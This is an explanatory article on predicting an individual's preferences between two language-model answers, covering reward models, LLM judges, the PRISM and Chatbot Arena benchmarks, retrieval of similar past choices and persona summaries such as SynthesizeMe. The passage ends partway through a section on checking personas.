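# Predicting what a person will prefer by showing a model their similar past choices

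## The task of predicting one person's preferences

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write many acceptable answers to one request, and people differ over which they like. Personalised preference prediction means predicting which of two new answers a particular person would choose, based on that person's past choices. Developers already train assistants on human choices between answers. Predictions for one user, rather than for the average user, could guide that training or pick the best of several drafts before the user sees any.

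Suppose two parents, Ana and Ben, each type "Explain gravity to a five-year-old" and receive the same two answers. One answer is three plain sentences about the Earth pulling things towards it, and the other is a story about a bear who drops a jar of honey. Both are accurate and suit a child. Ana picks the plain sentences and Ben picks the story. A rule that ranks the two answers the same way for everyone will mispredict either Ana's choice or Ben's.

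*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) works through the same problem for a whole population. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a system that always gives the majority's choice leaves 49% of people unhappy every time. A system that mixes the two answers in those proportions leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. Only a system that takes into account who is asking can do better. But the paper also shows that where everyone has the same preferences, a model that distinguishes between people gains nothing and will generally need more training examples to do equally well.

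### Scores for everyone and scores for one person

The basic unit of evidence is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two candidate answers and a record of which one the person chose. One way to predict such choices is to ask a language model which answer is better. A model used this way is called a judge, or a generic judge if it has no information about the person. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But it tended to favor the answer shown first. When two answers were very similar, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison both ways and counted a win only when the verdicts matched.

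The other common tool is a reward model, which learns from preference pairs to give each answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 will choose a. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

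Pooling data treats a real difference between two people as noise in measurements of one person, and the formula shows the effect. Suppose Ana's gap between the plain answer and the story is +2, so she would choose the plain one 88% of the time, and Ben's is −2, so he would choose it 12% of the time. A reward model that fits both with one pair of scores gives a gap of zero and a probability of 50%. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe the same problem with a formal and a casual answer, where the two scores end up roughly equal and satisfy neither user.

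The personal version gives each user u a separate reward function:

P(a preferred to b, for user u) = σ(R_u(a) − R_u(b))

Nobody can observe R_u directly, so *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as approximating R_u from a small set of the user's past pairs, then testing the approximation on other pairs from the same user. Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs, which the model did not see while adapting, on which the predicted choice matches the user's own. Guessing gives 50%. The measure doesn't reflect how strongly the user preferred one answer to the other, so a mistake on a near-tie counts as much as choosing an answer the user strongly disliked.

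A judge can adapt to a person without training, through in-context learning. The model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, while its parameters, the numbers set by training, don't change. Zheng and colleagues tested how often GPT-4 gave the same verdict when the two answers it was comparing swapped places. Adding three worked judgements to the prompt raised that rate from 65.0% to 77.5%. They warned that higher consistency may not mean higher accuracy, and the longer prompts cost four times as much. When the model is predicting one person's preferences, the examples, called demonstrations, are that person's own past interactions.

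Choosing which past interactions to show the model requires a measure of similarity, usually based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) converted the opening prompt of every conversation they had collected into an embedding of 768 numbers, then used a clustering program to group similar prompts. The program found 22 topics, but 30% of the prompts did not fit any of them.

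### Two records of people's choices

Those conversations make up PRISM, one of the two datasets behind most results in this field. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. Each participant first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from an assistant, then had up to six conversations with some of 21 language models. Two conversations could be about anything, two concerned the participant's values, and two concerned something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two answers at every later turn. These later answers are more alike, and their ratings are closer together. Kirk and colleagues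 also told the models to keep to 50 words or fewer, so PRISM is of little use for studying whether a person prefers long or short answers.

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) made public 33,000 of these conversations, collected from more than 13,000 users and 20 models between April and June 2023. The site has since collected over three million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). But most visitors cast very few votes. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) counts 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in the January 2024 data, an average of fewer than three per user.

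An Arena "user" may also be several people. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) explains that the voter identifiers in Arena's public voting log come from network addresses, which a household or an office could share. The paper also found that the same voters called both answers bad more and more often over time, even for pairs of models that had not changed, but in 2024 the share of decisive votes that went to the stronger model stayed flat. Choices between two answers therefore seem more stable than absolute grades, which favours preference pairs as a record of taste. All the answers in both datasets come from 2023 models, which are far weaker than those people use now.

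### How PersonalRewardBench narrows the data

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from these two collections. Arena votes are already pairs. For PRISM, they paired each answer with every other answer at the same turn, so four answers yield six pairs, and dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10%. They then applied three filters.

The first filter kept only users with at least five preference pairs, since a shorter record leaves too little to learn from and test on. This removed more than 12,000 of the 13,383 Arena users. Next, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, filtered out prompts that leave no room for taste, such as a request to put seven numbers in order. It was instructed to judge whether two reasonable people could disagree about which answer was better, and after tuning it matched hand labels 83% of the time. For the last filter, five language models, acting as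 generic judges, compared the answers in each pair in both orders. Ryan and colleagues discarded the pairs on which all five agreed.

| Stage | Chatbot Arena: pairs (users) | PRISM: pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| At least five pairs per user | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Room for personal taste | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Generic judges disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (723) |

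The starting figure for PRISM is the number of rated answers in the original data, not the number of pairs. Ryan and colleagues report the final number of PRISM users as 720 in some places and 723 in others. The table uses 723 because it is the total of their training, validation and test groups (280, 65 and 378 users).

The last filter matters most for interpreting results on this benchmark. It removes pairs where one answer is plainly better and leaves those on which the judges disagree. Some judges must be wrong on each remaining pair, so the filter itself pushes generic accuracy towards 50%. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracies of about 56% on the PRISM part and 64% on the Arena part for two large generic judges, while Zheng and colleagues reported 80% or more on unfiltered votes. A personalised judge that scores 60% on this benchmark may be doing something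 useful, though the same score would be poor on ordinary data.

The filter also has drawbacks. Ryan and colleagues regard a vote against all five judges as a likely slip or prank, and often it will be, but it may also be a sincere and unusual preference, which is exactly what a personal model should catch. Judges can also split because the two answers are nearly the same. The person's own choice may then be close to random, so no method should be expected to approach 100% accuracy.

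Most of the remaining records are short, with a median of 7 preference pairs per user in Arena and 22 in PRISM. The PRISM figure overstates how much information each record holds, because the 22 pairs come from a median of five conversations and many of them overlap. If a person rated answer a above b, and b above c, the pair of a and c adds no new choice. Ryan and colleagues split each record by date, using the first 70% for learning and checking and the final 30% for the test. The median Arena user therefore has about five pairs to learn from and two to predict. With so few test pairs, the 95% margin of error for a judge is about plus or minus 4 points on Arena, compared with 1.25 on PRISM, so a lead of two or three points on Arena may well be luck.

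Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) object in *Personalized RewardBench* that selecting suitable prompts does not tie the answers to the person. Their benchmark, whose name resembles that of the older PersonalRewardBench, uses a model to write one answer that meets a particular user's known criteria and another that avoids them. This gives a cleaner contrast, and human raters confirmed that the answers differ mainly in how well they meet those criteria. But the benchmark has only one query per user, and written criteria determine which answer counts as preferred, whereas PersonalRewardBench uses votes and ratings that people gave to answers they saw. The older benchmark is noisier, but it remains the closer fit for learning a person's preferences from their past choices.

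### Few choices, and no reasons attached

Every approach to the task runs into two difficulties, which Ryan and colleagues call data scarcity and preference attribution.

A few choices reveal little about a person, partly because each preference pair records only one of two outcomes. Seven pairs could sort people into at most 128 groups (2 to the power of 7), even if every choice were perfectly reliable and no two pairs tested the same taste. Tastes in length, tone, detail, humour, politics and religion would quickly use up that capacity. Any method that works from so few choices must also draw on other knowledge, either what a language model already contains about people in general or the choices of other users.

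Attribution is the problem of inferring why a person made a choice. Ana chose three plain sentences over a story about a bear. She may like short answers, dislike invented stories in a science lesson, or find talking animals tiresome. Each reason fits her choice but leads to different predictions. If she wants brevity, she will probably want a short answer about her tax return too. If she only dislikes talking animals, her choice doesn't help predict what kind of tax answer she will want. Her reason may also depend on the situation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *P-GenRM* that one person may want brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in a casual setting.

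The reasons and priorities people state are an uncertain guide to what they will pick. Barreto and colleagues write that people often cannot fully explain why they prefer one answer to another. PRISM's participants rated possible reasons for their choice of model, such as its response being well written. Those ratings closely followed their ratings of how well the model had performed, but only weakly matched what the same people had said they cared about in the survey. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the models or the design of the task may explain the weak match.

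Three approaches try to predict a person's preferences from such a record. Retrieval searches the person's history (all their recorded interactions and choices) for the few entries that best match the new prompt, and shows these to the judge as demonstrations. A persona summary gives the judge a short description of the person's tastes and values, usually written by another model. Per-user parameters are numbers, such as a small adapter or a user vector, that a model learns for one person and that change how it scores answers.

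## How similar past interactions are found and shown to the model

Retrieval assumes that a person's earlier choices on similar questions are the best guide to their next one. This is plausible when their tastes change with the subject. *EXACT* (2026) describes one person, from a dataset of choices between summaries, whose preferences varied by topic. But some tastes, such as a liking for frank answers, may affect a person's choices on every subject. The most informative past choice may then be about a different subject.

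### The procedure

Each time the person chooses between two answers, the system stores a record of the prompt, both answers and the choice. An embedding model converts the prompt into a vector, called an embedding, which the system saves with the record.

When a new prompt arrives with two candidate answers, the same embedding model converts the new prompt into a vector. The system then measures how close this vector is to each stored one, usually by cosine similarity:

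cos(q, x) = (q · x) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖)

Here q is the vector for the new prompt and x is a stored vector. The dot product q · x is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖q‖ and ‖x‖ are their lengths. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on direction. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

The system ranks the records by this score, keeps the top k, and writes them into the judge's prompt as demonstrations. *EpiPersona* (Zhang and colleagues) gives the full wording of such a prompt. Each demonstration contains an earlier conversation, the first answer, the second answer and the person's choice. The new conversation and its two answers follow in the same layout, without a choice. The judge must infer which answer this person is more likely to choose by relating the answers to patterns in the history, and may ignore past choices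 that aren't relevant.

In outline, the whole method is short:

```
store(history, prompt, answer_1, answer_2, choice):
    add (embed(prompt), prompt, answer_1, answer_2, choice) to history

predict(history, new_prompt, a, b, k):
    q = embed(new_prompt)
    for each record in history:
        record.score = cosine(q, record.vector)
    examples = the k records with the highest scores
    text = instructions + layout(examples) + layout(new_prompt, a, b)
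    return judge(text)        # "First" or "Second"
```

Judges tend to favour the answer shown first, so a carefully designed system calls the judge twice, once with the candidates in each order. Some systems also allow ties. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) splits the judgement into two rounds, both of which use demonstrations from the same person. In the first round, the model predicts whether the person has any preference between the two answers. The model goes on to the second round only if it predicts a preference. It then predicts which answer the person prefers, using only demonstrations in which the person took a side.

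### A worked example

Suppose Ana asks how to tell a friend that his business plan is weak. One candidate answer advises her to say plainly that the plan will lose money, and the other suggests praising the idea and hinting at the problem. Ana has four past choices on record. To keep the arithmetic simple, each vector here has three numbers, which stand roughly for friends and family, business, and health. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and a single number rarely has an identifiable meaning.

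The new prompt has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). All the vectors have length 1, so the dot product is already the cosine similarity.

| Past prompt | Stored vector | Dot product with the new prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing goods for a cousin's market stall | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 | 0.96 |
| A template for a business plan | (0, 1, 0) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 0 | 0.8 |
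| A birthday toast | (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0 | 0.6 |
| A medical question | (0, 0, 1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 1 | 0 |

With k = 2, the judge receives the market stall and the template. Suppose Ana chose a worked price list over general advice for the stall, and a one-page template over a long one. These choices suggest that she likes practical, compact answers, but they are little evidence of whether she wants bad news softened. Her medical choice is relevant because she picked the frank answer over a gentler one, but its similarity is 0, so it ranks last and the judge never receives it. The similarity scores are correct, since a medical question is unlike a question about a business plan. But the two cases share a reason for choosing, which a vector made from the prompt alone doesn't capture.

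Similarity matters more as the history grows, because with only four records the system could show all of them. Many Arena users in PersonalRewardBench also have histories so short that a judge with k = 5 receives every past choice, regardless of similarity.

### Citations and survey answers

The procedure took its present form in *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), which defined a person's history as past inputs paired with outputs that the person wrote or approved. It divided the work among three components: one turns the new input into a search query, one retrieves the k best entries from the history, and one builds the prompt. *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization* (2024) describes later methods in the same terms. LaMP is also a benchmark of seven tasks, such as writing a headline in a journalist's style or predicting how many stars a shopper will give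 a product. It was still in use in 2026, when *Less Is Personal* compared eight retrieval methods on six of its tasks.

In the LaMP task closest to preference prediction, a model is given the title of a researcher's new paper and two other papers, and has to pick which of the two the researcher cites. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Salemi and colleagues trained a small language model on the task and tested it on researchers who were not in the training data. With no history in the prompt, accuracy was 51.8%. Adding one random entry from everyone's histories gave 53.9%, and adding one from the researcher's own history gave 59.8%. Accuracy rose to 68.8% when they chose the entry with Contriever, an embedding model built for search, and to 64.9% with BM25, an older method that matches words.

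In this task, an entry helped more if it came from the person whose choice was being predicted, and more still if it was also similar to the new input. Topical similarity is bound to help here because researchers mostly cite work on their own subject, but it may help less when the choice depends on tone or values. Selecting entries by recency can also work about as well as selecting them by similarity. In a version of the task that tested people on their latest papers, the most recent entry gave 69.1% and the most similar one 68.8%.

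A month later, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, applied retrieval to survey answers. They took 100 respondents for each of 15 topics in surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They used a fifth of each person's answers, up to 16, as the history and had a GPT-3 model predict the rest. To choose which past opinions to show the model, they compared the embedding of each one with that of the new question.

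| Information in the prompt | Exact answers predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 43% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% |
| 3 most similar opinions | 51% |
| 8 most similar opinions | 52% |
| Demographics, ideology and all opinions (up to 16) | 51% |
| Demographics, ideology and 3 most similar opinions | 53% |
| Demographics, ideology and 8 most similar opinions | 54% |

Giving the model three similar opinions, with no other facts about the person, worked as well as giving it the full list of opinions plus demographics and ideology. Showing only the most similar opinions also beat showing the full list, by up to three points. The extra opinions in the full list were all true of the person, so they probably distracted the model. The gain was smaller under a looser measure that merged neighbouring answers such as "very likely" and "somewhat likely". On that measure, the full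 list scored 69% and the eight most similar opinions 70%, each with a margin of about one point. Results also varied by topic. Adding eight opinions to a prompt that contained demographics and ideology raised accuracy from 51% to 63% on guns but lowered it from 49% to 48% on automation.

Hwang and colleagues also describe a common error. One respondent, a Black Democrat, had said that the phrase "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well. The new question asked whether "supporter of the Black Lives Matter movement" did. From demographics and ideology alone, the model correctly predicted yes. With the past opinion in the prompt, it switched to the earlier answer, "does not describe me well". The two questions have almost the same form, so their embeddings are close, but the respondent's views on them differed.

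Past survey answers are easier to use than preference pairs in one respect, because they give the person's view directly. With a preference pair, the judge has to infer why the person chose one answer over the other.

### PersonalLLM: retrieval with simulated users

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, brought retrieval to open-ended answers from chatbots. They wanted thousands of users with many choices each, which would be very costly to collect from people, so they simulated them. They gathered 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight strong models of the time, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answer each one. Ten existing reward models then scored every answer. A simulated user is a weighted mixture of these ten:

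R_u(x, y) = w₁ · RM₁(x, y) + w₂ · RM₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀ · RM₁₀(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, RM₁ to RM₁₀ are the reward models' scores, and w₁ to w₁₀ are user u's weights, which add up to 1. For example, a user might have weight 0.7 on one reward model and 0.3 on another. If those two models score answer a at 2 and 1, its total is 1.7. If they score answer b at 1 and 4, its total is 1.9, so the user prefers b. A user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would prefer a, by 1.9 to 1.3.

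Zollo and colleagues drew the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. Its one setting, α, determines how evenly the weight is spread, and they used 0.05, a low value that puts most of the weight on a few models. With ten reward models, a user's largest weight averages at least 0.7, so a typical simulated user's preferences come mostly from one reward model, with smaller contributions from the others.

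The simulated users often disagreed. The most popular of the eight answers won a majority of users on only about half of the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues instead gave a reward model 500 short descriptions of people and had it score the answers for each, one answer won a majority on close to 90% of prompts. The simulated users' replies to survey questions also matched the spread of opinion in the United States better than those of language models in an earlier comparison. That result describes the population as a whole and doesn't show that any one simulated user resembles a real person, nor do Zollo and colleagues claim that it does.

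For the main experiment, they created 1,000 test users and gave each a single test prompt. For every user they retrieved the five other prompts whose embeddings were most similar to the test prompt. The user's favourite among the eight answers to each retrieved prompt became the winner, and the least favoured became the loser. Llama3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, then wrote a new answer to the test prompt with one, three or five of these examples in view, and the user's own formula scored what it wrote. Zollo and colleagues varied what the examples contained:

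- the winner and the loser, each labelled correctly;
- the winner only;
- the loser only, labelled correctly;
- the loser only, labelled as a winner.

Examples that showed only the preferred answer gave the best results. Adding the rejected answers made the new answers worse. Zollo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could imitate good answers but made poor use of the contrast between good and bad ones.

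Every version beat a prompt with no examples, even the one that presented losers as winners. All eight source models were stronger than the model doing the writing, so any of their answers could have taught it to write better. The gain over no examples therefore mixes better writing in general with a better fit to the user. Comparing the two losers-only versions avoids this problem because only the labels differ. Correct labels gave higher scores, so the model responded to what the user had liked and disliked. This doesn't show that it learned an individual taste, since an answer that one user ranks last of eight may be one that most users dislike.

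PersonalLLM provides limited evidence about preference prediction because its model wrote personalised answers and never had to predict which of two answers a user would choose. Losing answers from past choices may be more useful for that prediction, since the model has to tell two finished answers apart rather than copy the style of a past winner. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang and colleagues later tested the method as a judge, with one, three and five examples from real people. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) also uses PersonalLLM's data for pairwise prediction.

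Each simulated user's weights also stayed the same across subjects and over time, and every recorded choice followed the formula exactly. Real people change their minds, make mistakes, and may want bluntness from a doctor but not from a friend. The experiment does not test how well retrieval works in these cases.

### Borrowing from similar users

A new user has little history to search, and a long-standing user may ask about something new. One remedy is to search other people's histories as well. To test this, Zollo and colleagues gave each of 1,000 simulated users only five past choices, on random prompts that might be unrelated to the new one, and built a database of 10,000 other simulated users with 50 past prompts each.

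To find similar users, the system represented each person as a vector. The best method tested subtracted the embedding of the rejected answer from that of the preferred answer in each of the person's pairs, then averaged the differences. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the subtraction should cancel much of the topic and keep what set the answers apart. Vectors built only from preferred answers, or only from rejected ones, worked less well. The system then took the 20 users whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity to the new user's, searched their combined histories for the three prompts most similar to the new one, and showed the model the preferred answers to those prompts.

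This beat using the person's own five unrelated choices, but the gain was small. Every user was a mixture of the same ten reward models, so a large database was likely to contain close matches for almost anyone. Real people may be harder to match.

Shi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation with Collaborative Filtering for Personalized Text Generation*, train the search for similar users instead of relying on averages. Nobody has labelled which users are alike, so they make two altered copies of one person's history, for example by hiding some entries or shuffling a stretch of them. They then train a model to give the two copies similar vectors and other people's histories different ones. The trained model picks the m most similar users, and the system retrieves k entries from each. The retrieval score combines relevance to the query with fit to the person:

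score = (1 − α) · cos(query, entry) + α · cos(user, entry)

Here α sets the weight given to the person and is unrelated to the α in PersonalLLM. A second model then reranks the m × k entries and keeps the best k for the prompt.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the benefit of using similar users' histories with the task of writing a headline for a news article that mentions only "she" and "his". The journalist's own past articles suggested that "she" was Hillary Clinton. Articles by similar journalists also suggested that "his" referred to Donald Trump, and the generated headline came much closer to the real one. But those articles supplied a fact about the news, not information about the journalist's taste. In preference prediction, another person's choice is evidence about what someone will prefer only to the extent that the two choose alike.

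### What to embed and what to show

A personal judge built this way can embed the prompt alone or together with its answers. Embedding the prompt alone, as PersonalLLM does, is simple and finds past questions on the same topic. Adding the answers lets their tone and format affect the match. But answers are usually longer than prompts and full of words about the topic, so the combined vector may still mostly reflect the subject. It also doesn't record which answer the person preferred. Subtracting the rejected answer's embedding from the preferred one's, as Zollo and colleagues do to compare users, would keep that information for single choices too. The new pair has no preferred answer yet, but the system could compare the difference between its two candidates with the stored differences.

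In datasets like PRISM, several preference pairs can share one prompt. Embedding only the prompt gives those pairs the same vector, so they tie, and the top five records may all come from a single question. *EXACT* removes such repeats before it searches, which reduced one person's history to eight distinct prompts. Near-duplicates cause a milder version of the problem. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, point out that ranking by similarity alone can fill the model's prompt with redundant examples. Researchers have also trained models to select records as a set, as in *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (2026).

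The next decision is whether to show both answers or only the winner. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang and colleagues include a judge that receives a person's preferred answers and basic demographics, but not the answers that lost. Leaving those out roughly halves the length of each example, but it also hides what the winner was compared with. If Ana picked three plain sentences, her choice may be evidence about the length she prefers if the other answer was a long story, but not if it was three plain sentences with a mistake in them. A judge that receives only the winner can't tell these cases apart. PersonalLLM's result in favour of winners concerns writing, so it doesn't settle the question for judges.

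Showing the model more examples can add a useful past choice, but it also tends to lower the examples' average similarity to the new case. In the worked example, the average similarity is 0.88 with k = 2 and 0.59 with k = 4, but only k = 4 includes the medical choice. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) reports the same trade-off in predicting how individual people judge social situations. Similar comments from a person's past helped more than random ones, but each addition to a list sorted by similarity was less relevant than the last. Hwang and colleagues found that three opinions worked nearly as well as eight. Salemi and colleagues found that more entries usually improved results on LaMP but lowered them on some tasks. No single k suits every dataset, so developers normally choose it by testing several values on held-out choices.

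The mix of labels in the examples may also matter. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), which predicts how individual annotators label texts, compares similarity search with sampling that keeps each annotator's labels in their usual proportions. In preference prediction, the label is "First" or "Second". If the preferred answer comes first in every example, the model may learn to favor that position instead of learning the person's taste, so it makes sense to shuffle the order of the answers when storing them.

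Finally, the examples have to appear in some order, such as by date or with the most similar one next to the new prompt. *Less Is Personal* compares methods that include one that learns both which examples to select and how to order them. Kweon and colleagues treat the choice of examples as more important than their order or the wording of the prompt.

### The case for retrieval

Retrieval is attractive mainly because it keeps the person's own choices without paraphrase. A summary of Ana's history might say that she likes concise answers, but the stored pairs show how concise, on what kind of question, and compared with what. They may also contain patterns that a summary's writer would miss or have no word for. The system also doesn't have to decide in advance why Ana preferred three plain sentences to the story about the bear. By the time a new question arrives, some of the possible reasons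 may no longer matter. The judge still has to work out the reason at that point, so retrieval only postpones the problem of attribution.

The system can also use a new choice as soon as it has stored the record, whereas a summary needs rewriting and per-user parameters need further training. This helps when tastes change, although old choices stay in the store and may contradict new ones unless the system gives recent records more weight. Deleting a record is just as simple, though keeping raw conversations has its own drawbacks.

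Retrieval needs no training for each user and can work with a general model as it is. On LaMP, Salemi and colleagues reported an average relative improvement of 12.2% from adding retrieved history to the prompt of a model they had not trained on the tasks. The history helped on every task except rewriting tweets. Training a shared model once, for all users, to use retrieved entries gave a larger gain of 23.5%.

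Retrieval changes only the prompt, so it works with models that developers can use only through an API, which accepts and returns text without giving access to the model's parameters. Developers can also reuse the same history with a newer model, without learning the person's preferences again.

*Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, by Salemi and Zamani, provides the most direct evidence for this position. They used the same 11-billion-parameter model on all seven LaMP tasks to compare retrieval with small adapters trained separately for each user. On average, retrieval improved on the unpersonalised model by 14.92%, the adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. The adapters tended to do better for people with more data, and Salemi and Zamani conclude that retrieval is the better choice for people with little history.

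Salemi and Zamani's best retrieval method, however, used a trained component to pick a suitable search method for each input, rather than a plain similarity search. It reached 67.2% on the citation task, compared with 63.6% for Contriever alone and 50.2% for the model without any history. The benefit of retrieval also tended to shrink as histories grew, which they attribute to the difficulty of finding the relevant entries among many. None of the seven tasks involves predicting which of two answers a person would prefer, so retrieval's large lead over adapters may not carry over to personal judges.

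## Describing the person in a written summary

In the example with Ana, retrieval missed her choice of a frank medical answer because the new question was about a friend's business plan. A persona summary can avoid this. If a model reads Ana's whole history and writes that she wants bad news stated plainly, a judge can apply that sentence to medicine, business or any other subject.

The case for summaries assumes that people have stable traits that affect their choices across topics. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang and colleagues give the example of one person making a decision at work and another shopping online, who both prefer concise, direct answers because they value efficiency. They argue that retrieval picks up local or recent information and overlooks such lasting preferences. If so, the trait behind a past choice matters more than its topic, and a system should read the whole history instead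 of a few similar entries.

Text also has practical advantages. *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (2026) caps the length of each part of its summaries, so they stay short however long the history grows. The system writes the text once and puts it before every new question, with no search. The person can read and correct it. A developer can give the same text to a different model without retraining anything, whereas a small adapter works only with the model it was trained on.

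Ryan and colleagues tested this last advantage by having one model build each user's prompt and another use it. Prompts built by the very small Llama 3.2 3B still improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions. On the Arena data, however, the accuracy of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B depended heavily on which model had built the prompt. The prompts also contained some of the person's past choices, so the test doesn't show how well a summary alone transfers.

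### Where the description comes from

The simplest description is demographic. Ryan and colleagues list the person's age, gender, employment, education, marital status, religion, and countries of birth and residence. A demographic description doesn't require any past choices, so it works for a new user, but it can only suggest what people with those characteristics tend to prefer.

People can write their own summaries. PRISM's participants, for example, wrote a short statement of their values and another about how an assistant should behave. These statements are explicit but may predict the person's choices poorly.

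Some assistants keep a running list of facts about the user. To imitate ChatGPT's memory feature, Ryan and colleagues had a model write one to five insights about the user after each interaction, then gave the judge the whole list. Such a list might include the fact that Ana has a cousin with a market stall, but this would help little in predicting which of two answers she would prefer.

An inferred persona is a model's description of the kind of person who would make the choices this person made, based on the answers they picked and the ones they rejected. It is the only one of these descriptions that requires preference pairs, and the system can test it on other choices by the same person.

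These sources seem to complement one another. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang and colleagues gave a judge different kinds of descriptions of people in a sample of PRISM. Each kind alone raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points, while a combination of three raised it by almost four. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 predicted online shoppers' next actions better with personas inferred from behaviour than with personas assembled from interviews, demographics and personality profiles. The test covered only 15 shoppers, but it suggests that a detailed account of someone's life can be less useful than a record of what they did.

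### How SynthesizeMe writes a persona

SynthesizeMe, the method that Ryan and colleagues introduced together with PersonalRewardBench, tries to solve the attribution problem by guessing reasons and testing them. It uses the first 50% of a person's record for learning and the next 20% for checking. In outline:

```
reasons  = best of 10 tries at explaining the learning pairs, with no persona
persona  = description written from those reasons
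examples = best of 10 tries at explaining the learning pairs, with the persona
prompt   = persona + examples
           # "best" = highest accuracy on the checking pairs
```

In the first step, the model receives a past prompt and its two answers, but not the person's choice. It knows nothing about the person yet, so it guesses one to three things that might be true of them, then predicts which answer they picked. The system discards every explanation that led to a wrong prediction. For the question about gravity, the model might guess that Ana values brevity and predict that she picked the plain sentences, which she did. If it guesses that she wants to entertain the child and predicts that she picked the answer with the bear, the system discards that explanation.

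A correct prediction doesn't prove that the guessed reason is right. The guess that Ana dislikes talking animals could predict the same choice as the guess that she prefers brevity. The system therefore tries ten random subsets of the learning pairs, puts each resulting set of explained choices into a judge's prompt, and keeps the set that helps the judge best predict the checking pairs. For example, a checking pair with a short and a long answer about tax would favour the guess about brevity.

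In the second step, the model turns the surviving reasons into a persona in response to a single request. Ryan and colleagues improved the wording of this request with a program that tried many versions and favoured those whose personas gave the most accurate predictions for a separate group of users. The version it found for Llama 3.1 8B includes an instruction to imagine being a detective on a mysterious case.

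In the third step, the system repeats the guessing with the persona in the prompt. It again makes ten attempts and keeps the demonstrations that give the highest accuracy on the checking pairs. It does not consider similarity, so Ana's medical choice could be chosen over the one about the market stall because it helps to predict her other choices. The system then uses the same demonstrations for every new question, whereas retrieval selects new ones each time. SynthesizeMe's results are therefore evidence that past choices are useful as examples, but not that similarity is a good way to find them.

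Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe with judge models of three sizes on two datasets, and its best or joint-best prompt included demonstrations in five of the six combinations. They suggest that demonstrations convey nuances that the personas don't fully capture.

The check is also weak because a typical Arena record leaves only one or two pairs for it. A set of examples with no information about the person would pass a one-pair check half the time, so several of the ten attempts will often tie. PRISM users have about four checking pairs, some from the same conversation.

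The first step may also favour ordinary tastes. A model that knows nothing about the person is most likely to guess correctly when they chose what most people would choose, so an unusual choice, which might reveal more, is more likely to be discarded. SynthesizeMe can add up to four past choices without explanations, which may bring back some of the unusual ones.

### Whether the personas fit their owners

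Ryan and colleagues used PRISM to check the personas against people's own words. Before using any of the models, each participant wrote a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a model. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a persona and one of these statements, and asked whether the two were a strong match. They also paired personas with the statements of randomly chosen users.

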